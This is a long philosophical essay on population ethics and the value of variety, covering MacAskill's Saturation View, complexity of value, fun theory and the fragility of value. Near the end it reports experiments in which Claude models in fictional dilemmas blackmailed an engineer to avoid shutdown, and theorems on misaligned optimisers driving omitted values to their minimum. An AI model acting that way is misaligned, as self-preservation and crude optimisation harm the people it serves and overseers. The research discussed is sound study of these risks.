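MacAskill tests his weak feeling that varied tortures are worse by comparing two hells. In Diverse Hell, Satan gives each of an enormous number of people their own form of torture, and some suffer slightly more than others. In Uniform Hell, everyone is a copy of the worst-off person in Diverse Hell. Uniform Hell contains more suffering, so the feeling that Diverse Hell is worse needs some support. He looks for support in Dante's *Inferno*, the Greek Tartarus, and Buddhist and Islamic depictions of hell, which mostly contain a variety of torments. He admits that this evidence is mixed. The punishments differ partly to fit the sins, and the story of Sisyphus is frightening partly because he pushes the same boulder up the same hill forever.

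Someone who values a variety of joys can avoid the conclusion about hells by treating all suffering as a single type. The two hells are then equally varied, so Uniform Hell is worse. It is harder to decide whether there should be a limit on how bad suffering can make a world.

Suppose there is no limit to how bad suffering can be in total. In the earlier case of ten separate types, joy can never be worth more than 10, so 11 units of suffering would make any world bad overall. A realistic ceiling would be far higher, but enough suffering would still outweigh every possible good. Fanaticism would also return. A certain 1,000 units of suffering would be better than a gamble with a one-in-a-billion chance of 2 trillion units and bliss otherwise, because the gamble's expected suffering is 2,000 units and the bliss is worth at most 10. By the same arithmetic, 1,000 units of suffering would be better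 than all possible bliss plus 2 million people at welfare −0.001, whose lives fall just short of being worth living. With these implications, the view loses much of its advantage over the total view.

By default, MacAskill limits bad value in the same way as good value, which leads to what he calls the *cheap suffering* problem. Suppose a world already contains 999 units of one kind of torture, which lower its value by 0.999. More of that torture, in any amount, can lower it by at most another 0.001. One pleasure of a type the world lacks, with welfare 0.002, raises it by about 0.002. Adding a trillion more victims along with this one faint pleasure would therefore make the world better. One reader of Forethought's newsletter pointed out that if bliss and torment were both common enough already, it could be good to send endless numbers of blissful people to eternal torment so that one person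 could taste the first M&M.

MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against his view is how it treats very bad worlds. He replies that the problem arises for any view that limits how bad things can get. Suppose you think it equally likely that the universe is otherwise empty and that it already contains an enormous amount of suffering. You can do nothing, or you can choose an option that creates one barely good life if the universe is empty and a trillion lives of suffering if it isn't. On any such view, the second option has the higher expected value if the existing suffering is close enough to the limit. To avoid this, we must either accept fanaticism about suffering or stop maximising expected value.

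The defence shows that giving little weight to additional suffering isn't a special problem for people who value variety. But it doesn't make the implication easier to accept, because each victim's torture is just as bad for the victim, however many others there have been. Some people will prefer the total view's fanaticism to a theory on which a trillion more victims hardly matter.

MacAskill would reduce the problem by setting the floor on value extremely low, so that additional suffering would count for little only after astronomical numbers of near-copies. If the floor is further from zero than the ceiling is, some large and varied population of suffering lives would outweigh any possible population of good ones. He isn't sure whether that is a drawback. Treating all suffering as one type would make the problem more widespread, because the existence of one kind of torture would make every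 other kind count for less.

A LessWrong user suggested that the view already matters in practice because it implies that the suffering of factory-farmed animals is less bad than many people assume. Their lives are much alike, and human experiences may be more varied. With K at a trillion trillion, the number of animals on Earth would make almost no difference, but that calculation leaves out any suffering elsewhere in the universe.

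### A universe that already contains everything

Bostrom (2011) points out in *Infinite Ethics* that, according to modern cosmology, the world might well contain infinitely many happy and sad people. If so, the total view seems to imply that nothing we do matters, because adding a happy person to an infinite total leaves it infinite. The Saturation View handles some infinite worlds better, because it gives a universe with endless copies of one joyful life a finite score, which a few very different good lives would raise.

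One of MacAskill's readers objected that an infinite universe with enough randomness would contain every possible experience infinitely many times. Each kind of experience would already contribute as much value as it could, so no action of ours, not even murder, could change the value of the world. MacAskill agrees that we may well live in such a universe. It would not be perfect, because it would contain every kind of suffering as well as every kind of joy. If good and bad value have equal limits, its total value would be zero.

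MacAskill leans towards a different answer, measuring intensity with *hyperreal numbers*. These include infinite numbers of different sizes, and Ord (2025) uses them in *Evaluating the Infinite* to add up endless series. Each hyperreal number is represented by a list of ordinary numbers. The list 1, 2, 3, … represents an infinite number called ω (omega), and 2, 3, 4, … represents ω + 1, which is larger.

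On the simple curve x / (1 + x), a type of experience that already has ω units of welfare has a brightness of ω / (1 + ω), which is very slightly less than 1. Another unit of welfare raises the brightness by about 1/ω², which is greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number. Two more units raise it by about twice as much. So it is better to help two people than one, even in a universe that already contains everything.

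Differences this small can only break ties. Suppose you are 99.9 per cent sure that the universe is full in this sense. Any ordinary improvement in the other 0.1 per cent of cases outweighs every infinitesimal improvement in the rest, so you should choose as if you were certain that the universe is not full. This avoids paralysis, but only by making nearly every decision depend on a possibility you consider very unlikely.

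Choosing between types in a full universe would also require knowing how common each type is everywhere. Suppose a planner can get 10 units of welfare from an A life or 9 from a B life. If A lives elsewhere have 2ω units of welfare in total and B lives have ω, the A life adds 2.5/ω² and the B life adds 9/ω², so the B life is better. The effect is much stronger on the curve that stays straight for longer, with k = 10, where doubling the amount of a type elsewhere divides the value of any addition to it by about 2,000. Soft saturation therefore keeps distant aliens from affecting our choices when populations are small, but makes our choices depend on them when populations are infinite.

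There may be no fact about which type is more common. To apply the method to space, Ord adds up welfare outwards from a starting point, but acknowledges that our universe seems to have no privileged one. The running totals can also keep switching between positive and negative. For 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + …, they are 1, −1, 2, −2 and so on, so the sum is about ω/2 if we go by the odd places in the list and −ω/2 if we go by the even ones. An *ultrafilter* is a rule for deciding which sets of places count, and any choice of ultrafilter is arbitrary. Ord treats a comparison as settled only if every ultrafilter gives the same result.

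MacAskill says that on the Saturation View this indeterminacy affects only ties between worlds with the same ordinary score. But if our universe is full, every choice we face is between worlds tied in this way. With hyperreal numbers, the total view does better here, since a new person at welfare 10 adds exactly 10 whatever exists elsewhere. It does worse at ranking whole universes. If successive generations have welfare 1, −2, 3, −4 and so on, the total view doesn't determine whether that history is worse than one in which nobody suffers, most people have welfare 0.1 and a scattering of others are far better off. The Saturation View ranks the second history higher, as long as both contain the same range of good experiences.

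The planner could instead ignore everything outside the region that our actions can affect. Tarsney and Thomas object that this gives up the impartial aim of making the world as a whole better. This approach can also put people with the same values in conflict. Suppose a vast number of divers will live during this century. A planner at the start of the century wants painters to come next, but a planner at the end, who ignores the past, would rather make more divers.

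### People with unusual lives

If the Saturation View measures variety across whole lives, it can favour people for being unusual. Suppose a planner can give 1 unit of welfare to a hermit who keeps bees on a remote island, or 3 units to a worse-off office worker whose life is like countless others. If extra welfare in lives like the office worker's now counts for only a quarter as much as the hermit's, then on this view the planner should help the hermit.

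This is a major reason why MacAskill prefers to count experiences. A hot bath feels much the same to the hermit and the office worker, so it adds the same value whoever takes it. People with unusual lives then get no advantage unless their experiences are also unusual. Someone who sees colours when she hears music could have a stronger claim to a concert ticket than someone who would enjoy the concert just as much without seeing them. But counting experiences leads to the rollercoaster version of the Repugnant Conclusion.

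Another reader, who has an identical twin with a very similar life, asked whether he had less moral worth than other people. With soft saturation, two similar lives are worth almost exactly twice as much as one, so the twins lose almost nothing by being alike. Non-consequentialists can also say that what we owe a person doesn't depend on how much value their life adds to the world.

A commenter called Vitalik worries that valuing variety could favor inequality more generally. If a billion people all have moderately good lives, it might be better to give any extra resources to just one of them, because the world already has plenty of moderately well-off people and no wealthy tycoons. MacAskill replies that making someone richer adds variety only if it changes the character of their life. He accepts that an unequal world can be better when it is more varied, but says that inequality is never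 good if variety stays the same.

The formula can favour inequality even when nobody's type changes. Suppose 999 people have one type of life and one person has another, with nothing in common between the two types:

| World | The 999 | The unusual person | Total welfare | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal | 1 each | 11 | 1,010 | 1.92 |
| Equal | 1.02 each | 1.02 | 1,020 | 1.50 |

The second world has the same people with the same types of life, more welfare and no inequality, but it scores lower. This contradicts the restricted principle about equality that, according to Forethought's draft, the view satisfies. Giving priority to the worse off by taking the square root of each person's welfare doesn't reverse the ranking, and counting experiences instead of people produces the same result for 999 common experiences and one rare one. The view still avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, but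 it gives up more of our ordinary concern for equality than Forethought admits. MacAskill could answer that the first world is more varied because its welfare is less concentrated in one type. The restricted principle would then apply only when both worlds spread welfare over the types in the same way, so it wouldn't cover the planner's choice between helping the one unusual person and helping the other 999.

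## Complexity of value and fun theory

MacAskill argues for a varied future by proposing a different way to combine the value of many lives. Another argument for variety starts from how many different things people value. Eliezer Yudkowsky and other writers on LessWrong have long defended the *complexity of value*, the claim that what humans value has no short description. If they are right, no rule as brief as "maximise pleasure" captures what we want. That may suggest, though it doesn't prove, that the best future would be as rich as our values.

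"Complex" here refers to Kolmogorov complexity, so the claim is that any program that could distinguish very good futures from poor ones would have to be long. It does not mean that people like complicated things.

### Why our values might have no short description

Natural selection gave our ancestors separate desires for food, sex, friends, status and new places, rather than the single goal of leaving descendants, because people with those desires tended to have more children. We now pursue these things for their own sake. People enjoy sex just as much with birth control, for example. A very simple process has therefore produced a creature with many goals, which needn't have anything in common.

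Beliefs about facts seem to be different, because good reasoning about them may come down to a few rules, such as preferring simple hypotheses that fit the evidence. That would explain how minds that evolved to find fruit and avoid snakes could also discover general relativity. If our values don't come down to a few rules in the same way, then getting many familiar moral questions right doesn't guarantee that we will get an unfamiliar one right.

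The philosopher William Frankena listed things that people seem to value for their own sake, including life, health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, virtue, friendship, fairness, achievement, self-expression, freedom, peace, adventure and novelty, and the esteem of others. The list is only a few lines long, but the detail behind each entry might make our values complex. Suppose you ask a machine for worthwhile happiness, and it proposes a universe of tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. When you reject this, it suggests human brains with wires in their pleasure centres, and then people in virtual reality. You explain that you want people to have real relationships, and then you have to specify which relationships are good. Each correction adds something that the earlier ones didn't imply.

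A hedonist may answer that freedom and knowledge are on the list only because they make us happy. That reasonably explains why someone with little power would promote them, since releasing a prisoner may be the easiest way to make him happier. But suppose freedom raises a person's happiness from 6 to 8, while adjusting their brain raises it to 100 whether they are free or not. If freedom uses any resources, a planner who wants only happiness will drop it. Most people would still want to be free, which suggests that they don't value freedom only as a means to happiness.

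*Underestimating complexity of value because goodness feels like a simple property* offers a reason why the complexity of value is easy to miss. Our brains work out how good something is and show us only the result. A universe of tiny pleased programs then seems obviously the wrong kind of happiness, and we don't notice how much it would take to explain why.

### Whether reflection would simplify them

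The evolutionary argument is about the desires we have, and we might not endorse them all. The computer engineer Wei Dai raised this doubt on LessWrong in 2011. If our real values are the ones we would accept after careful reflection, much of the complexity could be part of our behaviour but not of our values. Someone with Tourette syndrome may curse at random without valuing it, and someone prone to gambling addiction would probably be glad to change that fact about their brain.

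Dai tried this on boredom by asking himself why he might not want a future in which nobody gets bored and everyone enjoys the same thing over and over. He found that he disliked anything that looks too easy, and the only reason he could find for this was a wish to show other people that he likes a challenge. He didn't want to base his values on that.

If an unflattering origin were enough to discredit a desire, we would have to give up most of our desires, and the desire for pleasure evolved too. But Dai's test is more demanding, because he asks for a positive reason to turn a feeling into a value. One reply to Dai was that someone who starts by protecting their complex values will probably keep them, while someone who starts by distrusting them will end up with few. Another was that some values are self-sustaining, since a person who wants varied experiences has a reason to keep wanting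 them. But false beliefs can be self-sustaining too, so this doesn't show that the values are right.

Dai's critics also argued that simple things are rare. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of 1,000 binary digits can be shortened by more than ten digits, so we would need strong evidence before concluding that the contents of a human brain reduce to one principle. This is a good reason to expect our desires to be complex, but it doesn't show much about the values we would keep after reflection, because reflection isn't random and people who reflect often look for general principles on purpose.

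Even hedonism needs a longer description than it first seems to. A hedonist has to decide which physical systems feel pleasure, whether two brains in the same state count twice, and how to handle infinite populations. A planner with "simple" values would still need long answers to these questions, although the answers would be about pleasure and how to count it rather than friendship or freedom.

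### What fun theory asks for

Even if we would keep most of the items on Frankena's list, we still wouldn't know what a very long future should be like to live in. In *Singularity Fun Theory*, Yudkowsky (2002) asked whether eternal life would be boring and whether we would ever run out of fun. He replaced that essay with a series of LessWrong posts in 2008 and 2009, which he called *fun theory*.

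One of Yudkowsky's starting points is the prediction that machines will do all the work while people play computer games. Good games take effort, so players might want a program that gets them past the hard parts. But then the designers might as well have made the game easier, and if they kept making it easier, the player would end up looking at a screen that says "YOU WIN" forever. Yudkowsky concludes that a long life needs goals that are good to pursue as well as good to achieve. He accepts that some goals are worth achieving even if you skip the pursuit. If someone offers you a cure for cancer for thirty dollars, you should take it, even if you would have enjoyed twenty years of research. But a goal like curing cancer leaves you with nothing to do once you have reached it.

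This makes the value of a life depend on what happens over time, not just on how things end up. One reader objected that memories are part of how things end up, so a good final state could include everything that matters about the past. But memories can be false, and Yudkowsky thinks it matters that you really ran the race, with your own strength and a real chance of losing.

He also thinks that people should have control over their own lives, so a race is spoiled if some outside power has already chosen the winner. An older list of his, the New Humane Rights, appears in the discussion of Dai's post *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome*. It includes a right not to have an outsider with different moral premises narrow down what you might come to want, and a right to be "noticeably unique within a local world". The second right requires much less variety than MacAskill does, because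 a planner could put a copy of you on every planet in the galaxy as long as no two copies were neighbours.

The last main part of fun theory is other minds. Yudkowsky wants the person he loves to be a real person and not a convincing imitation without feelings, even if he could never tell the difference. Other people can also give us things to do, although this is harder in a safe world, where nobody ever needs rescuing. His 2002 essay suggests games in which a loved one badly wants something she can't get alone, such as a kingdom in the online game EverQuest. For your help to matter, she would have to be unhappy if she failed, and Yudkowsky wasn't sure unhappiness was worth keeping for this purpose.

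Bostrom describes a way to create such purposes without anyone being in need. In the Clearer Thinking podcast interview *The path to utopia (with Nick Bostrom)* (2024), he imagines that you want your friend's wishes to come true, and that your friend wishes you would do something yourself. You then have a real reason to do it, and you can't hand the job to a machine.

### Novelty as learning

Fun theory's fullest treatment of variety is its account of boredom. In his essay *In Praise of Boredom* (2009), Yudkowsky ranks boredom among the top three human qualities, along with sympathy and consciousness. He means a selective dislike of repetition. Nobody should get bored with breathing, but playing one level of *Super Mario Brothers* until the end of time should be boring, and changing the colour of the pixels slightly each time should not make it any less so.

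Yudkowsky separates activities into levels. At the lowest are breathing and cell division, which have to repeat and which everything else we do relies on. At the top are activities like learning from evidence and caring about other minds, which can stay the same forever because there are so many ways of doing them. He thinks we should seek novelty in the levels between. He illustrates the top level with a conscious chess program that finds every game new until it gains access to its own code and sees itself running the same position evaluator and sorting routine for every move. He suggests that a mind able to edit itself could solve this problem by exempting the top level from boredom.

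But a mind that can exempt the top level from the need for novelty can exempt the middle one too, and then it would be content with *Super Mario Brothers*. Yudkowsky thinks wanting a steady supply of new things at the middle level is part of what humans value, and he doesn't claim that a mind without this desire would be irrational. An AI that wanted only paperclips would look for better ways to make them until further searching was no longer worthwhile, then use the best method it knew over and over. So we can't defend a taste for novelty by saying every intelligent being would need one.

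According to Yudkowsky, an activity is novel if you can learn an insight from it that you didn't already have. This criterion handles random static better than Kolmogorov complexity does, because static contains nothing to learn. We learn almost nothing from a new background colour, but very different things from composing a symphony and climbing a mountain. Learning is therefore a plausible test of which differences matter, at least for activities like these. It seems less suited to affection, because most people would still want a thousandth evening with someone they love, even though they may learn very little from it.

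The economist Robin Hanson doubted that most people share this taste for novelty. Many are happy to keep winning in the same way for years, and he thinks they want a new car or a promotion mainly for the status. Another reader contrasted people who play *Mario Kart* thousands of times with people who need every new *Final Fantasy*. If tastes differ this much, a future in which everyone sought novelty would lack one kind of person who exists now, so making each life more varied could make lives more alike.

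Tying novelty to learning also makes it relative to the learner. Suppose a trillion identical people on a trillion planets each work out for the first time why there are infinitely many primes. The proof is equally new to all of them. As with Bramble's version of hedonism, repetition within a life makes that life worse, but nothing in the theory counts against copying a life that contains no repetition. A future filled with such copies would be uniform, even though each life would include effort, love and discovery and be far richer than hedonium.

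### Whether novelty could run out

The best-known argument that novelty would run out is in Bernard Williams's essay *The Makropulos Case* (1973). It takes its title from a play by Karel Čapek about a woman who has used an elixir to stay 42 for three hundred years. Everything has become joyless to her, so she stops taking the elixir and dies. Williams thinks this would happen to anyone. In his view, *categorical desires*, such as wanting to finish a book or see one's children grow up, give us a reason to stay alive, whereas desires for food and warmth are mostly about how to live if we are going to be alive anyway.

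Williams presents a dilemma. If your character stays the same, eventually everything that could matter to someone like you will have happened. If it keeps changing, the person alive in ten thousand years may want such different things that her survival is no longer what you hoped for.

John Martin Fischer replies that some pleasures, such as good food and music, are repeatable, meaning that we can return to them indefinitely if we leave enough time in between. Others deny that people become bored whenever they have nothing to interest them, because someone who is serene, in the sense that she wants only to go on as she is, can't be bored. This answers Williams, but it won't reassure anyone who wanted an eventful future, because a permanently serene mind isn't very different from a unit of hedonium.

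Yudkowsky's answer in 2002 was that minds should keep getting smarter. A smarter mind tires of a given problem sooner, and after solving a Rubik's Cube it might see the four-dimensional version as the same problem. But it can also understand problems that were out of reach, and he argues that these outnumber the ones it has outgrown, because each extra binary digit in a problem's description doubles the number of possible problems. Humans, for example, find ape-level puzzles dull but have far more to occupy them than apes do.

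The number of problems exaggerates the supply of novelty, though. A Rubik's Cube has about 43 quintillion positions, but once you have learned a general method for solving it, very few of them can teach you anything. The supply of novelty depends on how many different insights there are, and nobody knows how quickly that number grows. Yudkowsky admitted that he had no mathematical proof, and the step from apes to humans is only one example. Novelty is also limited in principle, because a mind with a fixed amount of memory has a finite number of possible states and would have to repeat itself if it lived forever.

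His proposal also falls on one side of Williams's dilemma, because a mind that keeps growing won't keep the same character. This may be less of a loss than Williams feared. A seven-year-old will grow into an adult with very different interests, and few of us think she would be better off staying seven. We can be less sure about a change a million times as large, even if it is just as gradual.

### Feeling bored and being boring

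A civilisation with enough control over its own minds could remove boredom. Bostrom (2024) examines this possibility in *Deep Utopia*, which imagines a "solved world" where no practical purpose requires human effort and people can redesign their own nature. In a review, Calum Chace highlights Bostrom's point that people in such a world could abolish boredom but not boringness. Bostrom's example is Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, who has rewired himself to delight in carving perfect wooden legs for furniture. Peer's life is very boring, even though he is still delighted after carving hundreds of thousands of them.

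Boredom is a feeling, while boringness is supposed to be a fact about a life that doesn't depend on how anyone feels about it. A hedonist will say that nothing is wrong with Peer's life. Scott Alexander's review of *Deep Utopia* describes the opposite worry, that people in utopia will feel happy and full of meaning and that their feelings will be mistaken. This is close to what troubles people about the experience machine, except that Peer isn't deceived about anything.

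Bostrom expects each additional year of a very long life to be less interesting than the one before. He thinks civilisation as a whole will probably be most interesting around the arrival of superintelligence, then become much less interesting than it was in quiet periods of history, because the most important discoveries will already have been made. Chace doubts there will ever be a solved world, since every problem we have solved so far has revealed several more. That is a fair extrapolation from the past, but it doesn't show that later problems will be as deep as earlier ones.

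*Book review*, a post by another reader of *Deep Utopia*, mentions that Bostrom also asks whether an astronomically large population would use up the opportunities to be interesting. The answer depends on whether something has to be new to the person or new to the world. Suppose there are a billion discoveries worth making and a trillion people. If no one makes more than one, only one person in a thousand can be the first to discover something. But anyone can still learn what others have found, and learning it all at one discovery a day would take about 2.7 million years. In *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (Bi, 2025), Bostrom suggests that people with very long lives might make the supply last by leaving some mysteries unsolved, as one keeps a rare champagne for a special occasion.

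Only novelty to the world gives a planner a reason to avoid copies. If a life is interesting because it contains something that has never happened before, an exact duplicate is not interesting in this sense, however absorbing it is to live. But the example of the sculptor who unknowingly duplicates *David* suggests that being first may not matter much.

Bostrom also discusses the possibility that we may value interestingness only because seeking new information helped our ancestors. He doesn't give interestingness priority over welfare, and he notes that interesting times are often horrible to live through. In a footnote about preserving nature, he imagines aliens who want to protect Earth's psychopaths and death squads because they think it would be a tragedy to replace such diversity with a "monoculture of healthy, happy, well-fed people". He finds this appallingly callous. In the Clearer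 Thinking interview, he suggests that pleasure might be the single most important thing in utopia. He would then add the appreciation of beauty and truth, and after that activities with goals people set themselves, such as golf.

### Complex values and repetitive worlds

Human values could be extremely complex without calling for a varied future. In *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome*, Dai imagines an alien with all the values of a typical human, plus a desire to fill the universe with orgasmium that far outweighs the rest. As long as he can't act on that desire, he lives much like the rest of us. If he gained control of a superintelligent AI, he would produce a very simple universe, even though his values are at least as complex as ours.

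Dai thinks we might resemble this alien. We want many things, but a galaxy's resources may easily satisfy most of our desires, and the few that are harder to satisfy would then determine how we use nearly all of those resources. Suppose you value nine goods, including friendship, knowledge and beauty, and each reaches its maximum value of 100 when you devote one planet to it. You also value pleasure, which adds 1 for every planet of hedonium, without limit. With nine planets, you should devote one to each good and make no hedonium. With a billion, you should still devote nine to those goods and turn the other 999,999,991 into hedonium.

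A planner who ignored the nine goods would lose less than a millionth of the value. Dai points out that this result depends on adding the goods together. If you instead multiply the total of the nine goods by the total pleasure, a future without any of the nine is worth nothing, but the best plan still gives them only nine planets.

Simple values can also require a rich world. A hedonist might count each kind of pleasure only once. Given a way of telling kinds apart, her values take only one more sentence to state than ordinary hedonism, yet she wants as many different experiences as the universe can hold. One reply to Dai's post was that the best outcome for a simple goal must have a short description, because we can describe it as whatever best achieves the goal. This is roughly right, at least if there is only one best outcome, but Kolmogorov complexity isn't the same as variety. For example,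 "every possible page of text" is a much shorter description than most of the individual pages would need.

All four combinations are therefore possible:

| | The best future is uniform | The best future is varied |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple values** | Add up all pleasure | Count each kind of pleasure once |
| **Complex values** | Add up many goods, and copy the most efficient combination | Value many goods, with each kind of life adding less as it becomes more common |

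Getting from complex values to a varied future therefore requires the further premise that returns diminish within each type of life, and by enough to make a different type the better use of resources. Fun theory already accepts something like this within a single life, but the premise has to hold across the whole population. Yudkowsky explains well why a person gains less from a lesson she has already learned. To argue for a varied universe, he would also have to claim that her learning it makes it less valuable for a stranger in another galaxy to learn it.

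## Fragility of value: what is lost when values are slightly wrong

The *fragility of value* is the claim that strongly optimising for slightly wrong values loses most of what matters. If this is true, a future shaped by nearly human values might be hardly better than one full of paperclips. The claim is distinct from the complexity of value, which concerns how long a full description of our values would have to be.

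In *Value is Fragile* (2009), the best-known case for the fragility of value, Yudkowsky argues that unless the goals that shape the future inherit human morals in detail, it "will contain almost nothing of worth". He expects some readers to find this bigoted, since a galaxy of beings nothing like us might find great value in goals of their own. Yudkowsky would be delighted by such a civilisation, even if he could never understand its members' lives. But he thinks it would exist only if somebody's values favoured it. Wanting the universe to contain many kinds of mind is itself a value, and only some humans hold it. A machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would have no reason to create those beings.

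### Three minds that each lack one value

Yudkowsky imagines three minds, each with almost all human values and the power to reshape everything within reach.

One of Yudkowsky's imagined minds lacks boredom, so it finds a single highly optimised experience and replays it until the end of time. Another doesn't care whether its feelings are about anything real. It feels that it has made an important discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend, but it has done none of these things. Its life seems full of novelty, but Yudkowsky calls it boring and repetitive because the novelty is false. The last mind doesn't value conscious experience. It makes real discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky isn't sure such a mind is possible.

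In each case he thinks that losing one value makes the whole future worthless. He believes this about more than one value, but not about every value. Even such a powerful mind would have no reason to correct its mistake, because it would judge the correction by the values it already has, and a mind without boredom sees nothing wrong with repetition.

A hedonist will not agree that all three futures are worthless. She will agree about the one without consciousness, but she will think the one full of false discoveries is very good, and the one with the repeated experience may be exactly what she wants. That last case is also about repetition within a life, so it gives us no reason to reject MacAskill's Homogeneity.

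### A missing value and a wrong weight

Leaving a value out is different from giving it the wrong weight. Suppose a planner divides one unit of resources between happiness and variety, and the value of the future is

V = √(h × v)

where h is the share spent on happiness and v is the share spent on variety. Planners with different mistaken formulas would do this:

| What the planner maximises | Happiness / variety | Actual value |
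|---|---|---|
| The correct formula | 50 / 50 | 0.50 |
| A product with slightly too much weight on happiness, h^0.6 × v^0.4 | 60 / 40 | 0.49 |
| A product with far too much weight on happiness, h^0.9 × v^0.1 | 90 / 10 | 0.30 |
| A sum with nearly equal weights, 0.51h + 0.49v | 100 / 0 | 0 |
| Happiness alone | 100 / 0 | 0 |

A small mistake about the weights in the product loses only 2 per cent of the value, and even a large one leaves more than half. A planner who forgets variety loses all of the value. So does one who adds the two goods instead of multiplying them, even though she cares about variety almost as much as happiness. Happiness always looks very slightly better to her, so she devotes nothing to variety. A planner with the right list of values and nearly the right weights therefore also needs to know how the values combine.

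Now suppose the actual value is the average of h and v. Every split then scores 0.5, and a planner who has never thought about variety does as well as anyone else. Leaving out a value is a disaster only if more of the other goods can't make up for it. Yudkowsky assumes in his cases that they can't. That assumption is very plausible for consciousness, because most of us think a universe without it would contain nothing good. It would also hold for variety if, as Forethought has suggested, the value of the future is a product of factors that include diversity. But someone who thinks Homogeneity is the best possible world will deny that variety belongs in the product.

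### What the theorems prove

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose goal includes only some of them. All the attributes compete for limited resources. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot's optimising settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could take resources from it and slightly increase an attribute that its goal includes.

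How much this matters depends on how low the minimum is. In one of their examples, the designers of a content recommendation system care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. They value a state by adding up its four scores, whose squares can't total more than 100. The best state scores 5 on each, for a total of 20. Suppose no score can fall below zero, and the designers tell the system to maximise only revenue and engagement. It raises those two to about 7.1 each and lets diversity and well-being fall to zero. The total is then 14.1, about 30 per cent below the best.

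They can lose far more if the omitted attributes can fall further. Another of the paper's theorems covers worlds in which any change, taken far enough, becomes either impossible or undesirable. If an omitted attribute can fall low enough in such a world, the robot will eventually push the person's utility below any given level.

These results apply to variety only where it competes for resources with the goods on the planner's list. That competition might not begin until the search for the most efficient minds is over.

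In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) ask whether testing an agent's values in advance could rule out disaster. Researchers would train the agent until its values passed a test of similarity to human values, then let it optimise the world without limit. The agent's values are *catastrophic* if, as its power grows, the expected value of the world by human standards falls to the lowest possible level, whichever method of optimising the agent uses. They consider three kinds of world.

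In a finite world, the test limits the proportion of states that the agent and the humans value differently. If humans consider no state perfect, a single disagreement is enough for catastrophe. The paper gives the example of a railway junction with two switches, which can be set in four ways. Humans value three of these settings at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which causes a crash, at 0. An agent that agrees about the first three but values the fourth at 1 will cause the crash. Catastrophe takes more disagreement when some states are perfect, because an agent that still assigns one of them the maximum value might end up there. If humans assign at least three different values, catastrophe requires the agent to disagree about every perfect state and at least one other. With 1,000 states, 50 of them perfect, that is 51 disagreements, or 5.1 per cent.

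In a continuous world, where states can differ by any amount, no such test is strict enough. Suppose researchers require that the agent's values differ from ours by more than 0.01 in fewer than one in a million sampled states. Some catastrophic values will still pass, however small we make these numbers. The proof starts with human values and adds a very thin spike at the worst state, so that the agent considers it the best. A thin enough spike will almost never show up in the samples.

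In the third kind of world, which is closest to Yudkowsky's argument, the agent wants more of everything that humans want more of and differs only in how it trades these things off. If the attributes have limits, some agent of this kind will drive the value of the world down to a given level or below if and only if the value is that low in at least one possible state where no attribute can rise unless another falls. A restaurant's AI might care about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, and still serve as many terrible meals as it can. The planner with weights of 0.51 and 0.49 made a similar mistake.

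The loss depends on which combinations of goods are possible. Suppose humans value two goods at 2a + b and the agent values them at a + 2b. If a + b must equal 1, the agent spends everything on b and the humans get half the value they could have had. If a² + b² must equal 1 instead, the agent chooses a mixture and the humans get 80 per cent of the maximum.

These theorems all show that there are harmful values that would pass the test, but not that training is likely to produce them. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this, and expect the most natural values that pass a strict test to be well aligned with ours. Learning from human examples doesn't obviously favour values that rate train crashes extremely highly. We could try to estimate the probability of catastrophe by assuming that training favours simple values, but how simple something is depends on the language used to describe it, so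 we could make the estimate as high or as low as we liked by choosing the language.

### Values learned from examples

The researcher Katja Grace thinks Yudkowsky's examples depend on someone writing out a definition of human values and forgetting an item. Forgetting consciousness would be like describing a face and forgetting to mention nostrils. A system that learns faces from many examples may get some details wrong, but most of the faces it produces will have nostrils. Grace expects values learned this way to be much closer to ours than any definition a person could write. The resulting future might be a utopia, even if we could have thought of a better one.

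One objection to Grace's comparison is that recognising ordinary examples is easier than finding the best possible one. When researchers look for the image that most strongly activates part of a neural network, they often get noisy patterns that mean nothing to a person. A system that recognises happy lives well might give its highest score to something we wouldn't recognise as a life. Two futures that are almost the same in the system's internal representation may also seem very different to us. Grace's comparison is a good reason not to expect the crude omissions in Yudkowsky's stories, but we can't infer from it what would happen if a powerful agent searched for the highest-scoring future.

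Experiments with current AI models give some evidence about how far learned values carry over to new situations. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, put Anthropic's Claude models in fictional dilemmas where they could misbehave, such as by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training one model on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar dilemmas lowered its rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also included good ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. A much smaller set of conversations, in which people faced the dilemmas and the AI advised them, brought the rate close to zero and also did better on a broader assessment. So teaching a model why some actions are better can carry over to quite different situations, whereas training on near-copies of the test may fix little else. In December,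 however, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported that alignment training still often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. These findings don't fit neatly with either Yudkowsky's pessimism or Grace's optimism. They also concern how models act in particular situations, which may not tell us what kind of future they would create if they controlled a galaxy.

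### Which changes, and how much optimising

Alex Turner, who also works on AI safety, thinks that asking whether value is fragile leaves out too much. Fragility means sensitivity to a change, so we have to specify the change and what happens next. The change could be deleting consciousness from a list of values or altering the data that a system learns from. What happens next depends on how the agent makes decisions and whether people can correct it. Two people can agree about how far a machine's values are from ours and still disagree about the result, because one imagines the machine taking over the world in a week and the other imagines it as one influence among many.

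If the planner who forgot variety takes the split she likes best, the future is worth 0. She could instead pursue the same wrong values less hard by acting as a *quantilizer*, an agent that picks at random from the options it ranks highest. If she picks from the tenth of splits with the most happiness, the future is worth 0.20 on average. Choosing at random among all the splits would average 0.39, so pursuing the wrong values even this gently does worse than chance.

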